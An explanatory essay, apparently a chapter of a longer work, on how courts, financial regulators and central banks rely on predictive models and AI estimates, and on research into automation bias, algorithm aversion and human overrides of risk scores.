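In a merger trial, the judge decides which economist's estimate to believe. A court reviewing a regulation decides only whether the agency's reliance on a model was reasonable. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most US rulemaking, judges set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, this usually means the agency ignored something important or failed to connect its evidence to its decision.

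A court's decision to uphold a rule is weak evidence that the model behind it is accurate. Suppose an agency's model predicts that limiting a pollutant would prevent 400 deaths a year, and an industry model predicts 250. Officials decide how much weight to give each model, and the court decides how far to trust the officials. If they published their model, answered the industry's criticisms and explained why they preferred 400, the court will probably uphold the rule even if the judges would have guessed 300.

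### How far courts trust official predictions

The leading case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed, when licensing nuclear plants, that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful. Nobody could check this because no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent, saying that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

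The Court also deferred because the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and used the assumption for a limited purpose, as one figure in a table of a plant's environmental effects. Other figures in the table were cautious. For example, the Commission assumed that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before the storage site was sealed. An agency that hides its doubts, or bases a whole rule on one optimistic number, has a weaker claim to deference.

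In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a generic model of how pollutants disperse as gases to class MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, as a high-risk air pollutant. MDI is solid at room temperature. The court accepted that an agency may use a general model without tailoring it to every chemical, but it found no rational relationship between this model and MDI's known behavior.

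A model can also stop fitting because circumstances change. The EPA had worked out cost-effective pollution controls for 23 states, but other courts then suspended the decisions that had brought 12 of them into the plan. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused the plan by five votes to four because the EPA had probably not explained whether the same controls made sense for the remaining states. The dissenters thought that the EPA's method didn't depend on the number of states. If they were right, the numbers were sound and the agency lost because it had left out a short explanation.

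Agencies must also let the public examine their modeling methods. A federal trucking regulator raised the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11, relying partly on a model of how crash risk rises with driving time. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 11-hour limit because the regulator had given the public no chance to comment on how it had modeled that risk.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions left most of this in place. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. But the Court noted that the 1946 Act still requires deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices. In the pollution example, judges would decide whether the statute lets the agency count deaths among people outside the United States, but would still defer to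 its estimate of how many deaths there would be.

The US Supreme Court strengthened judicial deference to agencies' predictions in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a Utah basin, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court had required more analysis of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges owe substantial deference to an agency's predictions and to its choice of where to stop analysing. The statute in the case requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to choose the least harmful option. Courts may look harder at a model when the agency needs its result to justify a rule.

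### Would courts defer to an AI's analysis?

All these cases involved models that agency staff or their contractors could explain. It is much less clear what a court should do if an AI system produced the figure of 400 deaths.

The first argument for deference is that Congress gave the decision to the agency and usually did not prescribe a method. Agencies have long bought models from contractors, and courts have reviewed the agency's explanation without asking who wrote the code. Officials can use their expertise to choose an AI system, test it on past rules with known effects and decide whether its answer makes sense. Judges are no better at assessing an AI's estimate than they were at assessing nuclear waste. If they refused to defer, agencies might go back to older methods that are less accurate but easier to defend.

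The argument against deference is that *Baltimore Gas* rests on the agency's special expertise. If officials cannot explain why a system produced 400, their expertise has contributed little to the number. The agency may also have no advantage over its opponents, who can often buy the same commercial model. They could reword the question slightly and show the court that the model now produces 150. That seems a realistic threat, given how much the wording mattered in He's tests.

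The trucking case suggests that an agency must reveal enough of its method for critics to engage with it during public comment, but an AI supplier may refuse to reveal its training data or may withdraw the model before the comment period ends. The agency also cannot repair the record later by asking the AI to explain itself, because courts judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). This rule matters more for language models than for human experts because a language model can always produce a plausible reason afterwards.

 

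The outcome will probably depend on what the AI did. If an agent wrote a conventional dispersion model and agency engineers reviewed it, the result is much like a contractor's model. A number taken directly from a language model looks more like the MDI case, because nobody can show that the method suits the question.

### What agencies have used AI for so far

The best-documented uses in 2025 and 2026 mostly involve text, not estimates of a rule's effects. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to find federal regulations that no statute requires. The housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. Under the plan, agency staff would review the tool's selections, and one employee told the paper that the tool had misread the law in several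 places. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not defer to such a reading, whether a person or an AI tool produced it.

Virginia began a similar review of its state regulations that month, using AI to flag duplicated requirements and conflicts with statutes. The British government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Officials first tried it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and compared its work with human analysts' work. An official can check that kind of work by reading a sample of the responses.

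Rules drafted with AI are harder to check. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Staff were to review the drafts, but the department wanted to produce rules much faster, which would leave less time for review.

A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. An AI estimate that determined how strict a safety rule should be might qualify, but an agency could argue that its officials made the decision and used the AI only to help with paperwork.

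### Model risk management in banks

Bank regulators have written detailed guidance on relying on models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to treat models as a source of risk. Under the guidance, someone independent of the people who built a model should validate it by examining its design and comparing its output with what happened. Banks should also record each model's purpose and limit its use for other purposes. For example, a model that predicts losses on ordinary mortgages may be useless for loans to property developers.

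The regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas, including "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. It also warns that several models can fail together if they share data or assumptions.

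The new version is looser in other respects. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Under it, the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if it takes extra care, such as restricting the model's use.

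The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. A footnote describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk policies. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on these systems. For now, a bank that uses a language model to estimate its recession losses has less specific guidance than one that uses a simple regression. If an AI agent writes the regression, the guidance presumably covers the regression but not the agent.

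Comparing a model's output with actual outcomes also works poorly for what-if models. A bank can check its loss model against past years, but few of those had 10 percent unemployment. The guidance offers other checks for such cases, including comparison with other models and tests of alternative assumptions.

### From an assumed recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test turns what-if estimates into requirements more directly than almost any other official model. The Fed assumes a severe recession, estimates how much each large bank would lose, and uses those estimates to set how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is the funding that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

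The scenario sets a path for unemployment, house prices, share prices and other variables. In 2026 it took unemployment to 10 percent. The Fed's models then turn that path into losses. For many loans, the basic calculation is

expected loss = chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

If a bank has $40 billion in credit card loans, 15 percent default in the recession, and the bank loses 90 percent of each defaulted balance, the loss is $5.4 billion. Other models estimate trading losses and the income the bank would still earn.

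Suppose a bank has $500 billion in assets, after weighting them for risk, and $65 billion in capital, a ratio of 13 percent. In the scenario it earns $30 billion and loses $50 billion, so its capital falls to $45 billion, or 9 percent. (These figures are invented and ignore tax.) Under the formula in use since 2020, its stress capital buffer is the 4-point fall plus a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 points. The buffer sits on top of a 4.5 percent minimum:

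| | Fed's loss estimate | Losses 10 percent lower |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in the scenario | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| Fall in capital ratio | 4 points | 3 points |
| Stress capital buffer | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Minimum plus buffer | 9% | 8% |
| Capital required | $45 billion | $40 billion |

A 10 percent error in the loss estimate therefore changes the requirement by $5 billion. As in the AT&T case, the result is the difference between two large numbers.

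The estimate is also hard to check afterward. In April 2020 US unemployment went well above 10 percent, but bank loan losses stayed far below what a stress test would have predicted, largely because the government sent money to households and firms. The scenario had not included that support, so the episode revealed little about whether the models were accurate.

### The dispute over secret models

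For years the Fed described its models in general terms but did not publish them in full. Its main reason was that banks could study the equations and move into assets whose risks the models underestimated. If they all did so, they would be exposed to the same underestimated risks. Banks replied that their requirements fluctuated from year to year, and that they could not challenge or plan for a requirement they could not reproduce.

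The prospect of judicial review pushed the Fed towards the banks' position before any court had ruled on its models. On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek comment on major changes to its stress tests. The Federal Reserve's *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024) attributes the decision to changes in administrative law. Industry groups sued the same week. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, as disappointed that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

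In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models, including their equations and assumptions, and to take public comment each year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. It then froze existing capital buffers until 2027 so that new ones could draw on models that reflected public feedback (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test showed the smallest fall in capital since 2020, but no bank's requirement changed (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

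The Fed adopted its stress test reforms on September 30, 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will also average each bank's results over two years. Averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only models the public has commented on (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, in Chinese). The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

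Averaging alone could plausibly produce a reduction of that size. Each year the newest result replaces the oldest of the two, so

change in the average = (newest result − result dropped) ÷ 2

Averaging a bank's stress test results over two years halves the typical yearly change if results two years apart differ by about as much as results one year apart. But averaging also delays the buffer's response to a real change in risk. If a bank becomes riskier and its stress losses rise permanently by 2 points, its buffer rises by only 1 point in the first year.

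Michael Barr, the governor who voted no, warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, argues that the Fed should stop setting capital requirements with a test he considers increasingly hollow, and should instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

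Before 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies, set part of their capital requirements with a stress test whose details it had published as a regulation. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator never re-estimated the model while the mortgage market changed, and that it badly underpredicted losses. Both companies had to be rescued. A regulator can still change a published model, but a formal comment process slows each change and gives the regulated companies a chance to oppose it.

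The banks still have a good point that outsiders can find mistakes in a published equation, while a $5 billion mistake in a secret model could survive for years. On balance, disclosure seems right for the models, where errors are the main danger, but less clearly right for the scenarios, because a bank that knows next year's recession scenario in advance can prepare for that recession and no other.

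### How the Bank of England mixes model and judgement

Central banks set interest rates without a formula like the one for the stress capital buffer. At the Bank of England, a nine-member Monetary Policy Committee votes on the rate after seeing a forecast that combines models with the judgement of staff and members. After inflation rose far above forecast in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review the process.

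Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, describes a forecasting cycle of about five weeks. Staff update the previous forecast with new data and present it to the committee, whose members then add their own judgements. For example, members came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they raised the forecasts for wages and inflation. They typically add new judgements to those from earlier rounds.

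By then, staff no longer used the main model, COMPASS, to estimate the effects of interest rates. It served mostly as a framework for adding up the results of other models and human judgements. In COMPASS, people always expected inflation to return to 2 percent in the long run, and the economy tended to return to normal too fast. Bernanke was concerned that repeated small adjustments can "paper over problems with the models". For example, if staff correct a wage equation by hand every quarter, the forecast may look reasonable while nobody repairs the equation.

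The Bank's accuracy had deteriorated about as much as that of other central banks, and he did not find that it forecast worse than they did. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found its inflation forecasts still accurate against common benchmarks. The Bank has since rerun its August 2021 models with the energy prices and other conditions that followed, much as Howerton and Lessler suggest for epidemics. In his speech *Central reservations* (2026), committee member Alan Taylor said that those conditions and other global factors explain much of the largest error.

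Taylor describes a subtler problem in later forecasts. The Bank assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets, which he thinks has been too high. Suppose that with this path the models put inflation in three years at 1.6 percent (an invented figure), while the committee expects about 2 percent. To close the gap, the forecast has to include extra demand, such as a recovery in consumer spending. Taylor says that the expected recovery did not happen and that from February 2025 to February 2026 the forecasts consistently overestimated inflation and activity. His account supports his own view that policy was too tight, but others can check the pattern of errors.

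### The move to scenarios

Bernanke recommended publishing alternative scenarios beside the central forecast. In April 2026, with a war in the Middle East driving up energy prices, the Bank went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast. Inflation peaked a little above 3.5 percent in Scenarios A and B and above 6 percent in Scenario C. Each scenario combined an assumption about energy prices with one about how strongly wages and other prices would respond. Taylor's speech fills in two of the missing combinations, T and M:

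| Energy prices | Little further response | Usual response | Stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow market prices | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Rise sharply and stay high | | | C |

The published scenarios change the energy and wage assumptions together, so a reader who compares A with C cannot tell how much of the extra inflation comes from each. Taylor considers T the closest to a traditional central forecast. He argues that the Bank still needs one because every scenario departs from some baseline, and an error in the baseline carries over into all of them.

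The Bank of England also calculated the interest rates that simple formulas would give in each scenario. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (April 2026) points out that these formulas assume everyone knows which scenario will happen. The Monetary Policy Committee did not know, and voted 8–1 to leave the rate at 3.75 percent.

By November 2026, the Bank of England had returned to a central projection, accompanied by two scenarios. Inflation in September had been 0.4 percentage points higher than the Bank projected in July, mainly because fuel prices rose when it had expected them to ease. The Monetary Policy Committee raised the interest rate to 4 percent. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November says the formulas inform the committee's assessment but "do not translate mechanically" into its decisions.

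That lets the committee override a good model as well as correct a bad one. Bernanke suggested using scenarios to split past errors into the parts due to judgement, assumed conditions and other causes. An agency that adjusts an AI's estimate could do the same if it saved the original output, each adjustment and the reason for it. Without the original output, nobody can later tell whether the officials improved the estimate.

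## What people do when a model advises them

Officials who adjust or follow a model's estimate usually can't find out whether the other choice would have been better. Researchers have studied the same choice in flight simulators, forecasting games and bail courts, where they can often work out whether the person or the model was right. They have found that people follow bad advice they could easily have checked and also reject good advice from models that are more accurate than they are.

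### Two errors with an automated aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied two errors that make up automation bias. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt from an automated aid even though other available information contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

In their experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press the right button when something happened. Half had a computer that told them when to respond. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong but said that the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the computer stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the average results:

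| | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the computer was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the computer was silent (6 events) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the computer missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the computer also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. But they did better overall, because the computer was right on most events. The totals imply that each correct prompt added about 0.13 correct responses and each failure removed about 0.5. A computer that failed about one time in five would have given the students no benefit if they had relied on it just as heavily.

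An official who reads an AI-generated merger analysis can make errors of commission or omission. It would be a commission error to accept a predicted price rise of 9 percent when the companies' bidding records clearly point the other way. It would be an omission error to overlook a new brand that is about to enter the market because the analysis never mentions it. Omission errors seem more dangerous for what-if estimates, since nothing in the analysis prompts anyone to check for what is missing. Officials' other evidence can also be wrong, so following a model against it is not always a mistake.

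People may not know how much they rely on a machine. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. So when an official says that an AI estimate was only one factor in a decision, that is weak evidence of how much the estimate influenced it.

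### When people reject a better forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found the opposite problem. In one of their five studies, 361 people predicted business students' performance from their application data. Some first saw 15 predictions from a statistical model, along with the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Most of those who could compare its results with their own had seen it do better.

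The same thing happened when people ranked US states by airline traffic, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing a human forecaster make mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested people who had not seen a model make mistakes. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds), and let them revise their guesses. Some heard that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

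weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

In one experiment, participants gave advice an average weight of 45 percent when it came from an algorithm and 30 percent when it came from other people. A weight of 50 percent means moving halfway from the first guess to the advice, such as changing a guess from 143 pounds to 153 after receiving advice of 163. In another experiment, 88 percent of participants preferred to base their bonus on a model's estimate rather than a stranger's, and 66 percent preferred the model's estimate to their own.

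The two sets of results are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the aversion studies also preferred the model, or were indifferent, before they saw it make mistakes. Appreciation seems to be common before people see errors, and aversion afterwards.

People without a strong view of their own will probably give an AI's what-if estimate a good deal of weight at first. If they give it too much, experience will rarely correct them, because there is seldom an outcome to check the estimate against. A visible mistake on a minor point could instead lead them to give it too little weight. In *Weber*, the New York trust case, the judge distrusted Copilot partly because its three answers differed by about 0.3 percent.

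Experts respond to advice differently from the public. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The evidence that discounting advice made them less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they discounted it, because the accuracy result covers only three forecasting questions, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

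### Risk scores in Virginia

Courts provide the best evidence from real decisions. Many US judges receive a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Most scores come from simple formulas based on age and criminal record. When a judge detains a defendant, the score is a counterfactual estimate.

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff, and so were recommended for leniency, with those who scored just above it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those recommended for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23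 percent shorter.

Judges clearly paid attention to the scores, but they imposed an alternative to jail or prison on fewer than half of the people for whom the system recommended one. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. They found that imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not fall overall, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

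One reason was that young people received higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

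A judge who overrides a high risk score for a 19-year-old may accept the prediction and still think prison is wrong for someone so young. Counting overrides therefore doesn't show how often people distrust a model. An institution that wants to learn from overrides should ask officials to record whether they disagree with the estimate or with the decision it would lead to.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

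In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a score called the Public Safety Assessment before deciding whether to require cash bail. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), calls this the first real-world field experiment of its type. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

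A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, or by requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can observe only the first kind of mistake, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

Randomisation gets around it. Suppose 1,000 arrestees go before a judge without the score and 1,000 before a judge with it (invented figures):

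| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no offence | 560 | 590 |
| Released, then offended | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail required | 300 | 280 |

Let N be the number in each group who would stay out of trouble if the judge released everyone. Because the groups were random, N should be about the same in both. The number who faced bail unnecessarily is N − 560 in the first group and N − 590 in the second. So the score prevented 30 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever N is. It also prevented 10 offences by people released, for a total of 40 fewer mistakes.

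In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to either type of mistake. It raised the share of decisions that matched the recommendation only from about 70 to 75.5 percent.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the score alone had decided. No group in the trial tested this. When the score favoured release but the judge required bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases. Despite this uncertainty, they found that the score alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

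Part of this difference arises because the score is stricter than the judge. Without the score, the judge required cash bail in 25 percent of cases, while the score recommended it in about 36 percent. A stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary bail, even if its predictions are just as good. A county could keep the score and raise the threshold at which the score recommends bail.

A second trial, in Utah, showed the opposite pattern. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files. The score recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of them. In those cases, judges who did not see the score ordered such release 20 percent of the time, and judges who saw it did so 28 percent of the time. Overall agreement with the recommendations rose by about 6 percentage points, almost the same as in Wisconsin.

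Imai and colleagues also object to the scores themselves. A risk score estimates what a defendant would do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Some people would offend with or without bail, and for others bail could make offending more likely. A judge needs to know what difference bail makes, just as the health agency choosing a vaccination campaign needs to know the difference between two scenarios. If a score does not estimate that difference, some overrides are reasonable even when its predictions are accurate.

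### Which overrides help

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied individual judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. The scores were not randomised, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others.

As an invented example, suppose judges who release 70 percent of low-scoring defendants see 10 percent of those released miss court or face a new arrest. The rate is 11 percent for judges who release 80 percent, and 12 percent for judges who release 90 percent. The judges' defendants should be similar on average, so the trend suggests that a judge who released all low-scoring defendants would see a rate of about 13 percent. The researchers extrapolated in this way to estimate what would happen if the algorithm released the same share of defendants as a given judge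 but chose them by score. Unlike the Wisconsin comparison, this one does not penalise either side for being stricter.

About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

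The better judges were about as lenient and experienced as the rest, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money. The weaker judges put too much weight on facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

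These estimates depend on the extrapolation and on what judges are trying to achieve. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a conflict like the one over youth in Virginia should matter less, though it may not disappear. The researchers found similar results with other methods of extrapolation and other definitions of misconduct.

Letting officials with good records override a model more freely would be better than letting every official override it or letting none. Identifying those officials takes hundreds of decisions with known outcomes, though, which bail courts can collect but merger courts can't.

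### Who gets the blame

Judges also respond to how a recommendation affects their own exposure to blame. Some of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who would not have. A low risk score partly protects the judge from that blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, apart from any effect of the prediction itself.

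*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before a vote, judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly disregarded a sentencing risk tool introduced in 2020, and argues that individual distrust can't explain this.

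Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges' use of risk scores and concluded that the scores have had modest effects at most, with no sign that judges rely on them too much. They think this should calm fears of automation bias. That seems right for risk scores, but it is weaker evidence about an AI system that writes several pages of fluent analysis. A judge who has set bail thousands of times also has a strong view before seeing a score, while few judges have that much experience with the price effects of a merger.

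### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest trial of wrong advice from a language model. The trial randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. These were all correct for one group but contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. The group given errors scored about 14 percentage points lower.

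The comparison group had correct advice, so part of those 14 points comes from losing good help rather than from being harmed by bad help. Half the cases contained errors, probably a higher share than a doctor would see in practice. Even so, these doctors had the training that many institutions propose as a safeguard, and it did not fully protect them.

An earlier experiment used a task closer to policy analysis. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave consultants from Boston Consulting Group a business problem based on spreadsheets and interview notes. They chose a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants who could use GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Current models would probably solve this problem, but officials will keep using newer systems on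 harder problems.

Flawed advice can still help. In the forecasting experiment with 991 people, the researchers told one assistant to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events happen. Participants who used it still became more accurate. They could get facts and arguments from it and talk with it before settling on their own forecast. The doctors and consultants received advice that pointed to a specific wrong answer, which seems much harder to resist.

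### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, though institutions often assume it will do better than either.

Two of the experiments show both results:

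| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people improved with the AI's help but would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. In the bird task, people were better than the AI and could apparently tell when to trust it. Across the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

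The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations showed a loss on tasks that involved choosing among fixed answers and an average gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. But only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and their average gain was not statistically significant by itself. Drafting a range of scenarios is closer to a creation task, while deciding whether a merger would raise prices is closer to the hotel-review task. An institution may therefore get more from AI by using it to suggest scenarios than by asking officials to approve or reject its conclusions.

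The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved systems like today's. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and the pooled results suggest that human adjustment will then more often make the outcome worse. For most what-if estimates, though, nobody knows whether the person or the AI is better. An institution might still prefer to combine the two for other reasons, such as needing someone to answer for the decision. It can also combine their estimates with a fixed formula instead of leaving the weighting to an official's judgement.

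### Do the usual remedies work?

The most common proposal is to have the AI explain its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the pooled experiments, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI did together. An explanation can still help someone who has the time and knowledge to check it, such as an opposing economist.

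Displaying the AI's confidence is a little more promising. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that it helped people judge when to trust the system but did not make their decisions more accurate. Displaying confidence would also mislead people if the stated confidence were wrong, as the models' ranges were in the measles forecasts.

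Some institutions could ask officials to decide before they see the advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tried this with veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Deciding first therefore helps protect people against bad advice, but it also leads them to reject some good advice. That might be acceptable for an official who knows the subject, but not for one who would only be guessing.

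The best early test of training is a second simulator study in Skitka's report, with 144 students. The computer gave six wrong instructions:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the computer against the gauges | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and here are the errors people tend to make | 2.59 |

Only the last version significantly reduced commission errors, and none reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. Alberdi (2009) argues that training and new procedures do not address all the causes of apparent over-reliance. For example, someone may rely on an alarm because checking everything else would take too long, and they would still lack the time after being told to be careful.

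To catch omission errors, an official needs a source other than the AI for what to look for. An agency could list the factors it expects to matter before opening the AI's analysis, then check which ones are missing. This plausibly follows from the evidence, but the trials described here did not test it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An agency could let officials change an estimate by up to 10 percent without approval and require written reasons for anything larger. This would keep a good model in use and limit the damage from poor overrides, but it would not help when everyone accepts a bad model.

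### Laws that require human oversight

Many laws and policies nevertheless rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they let an agency adopt a flawed or controversial tool on the grounds that an official will review its output, and let the supplier and senior managers blame that official when something goes wrong.

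Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, with evidence from tests. The public could then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

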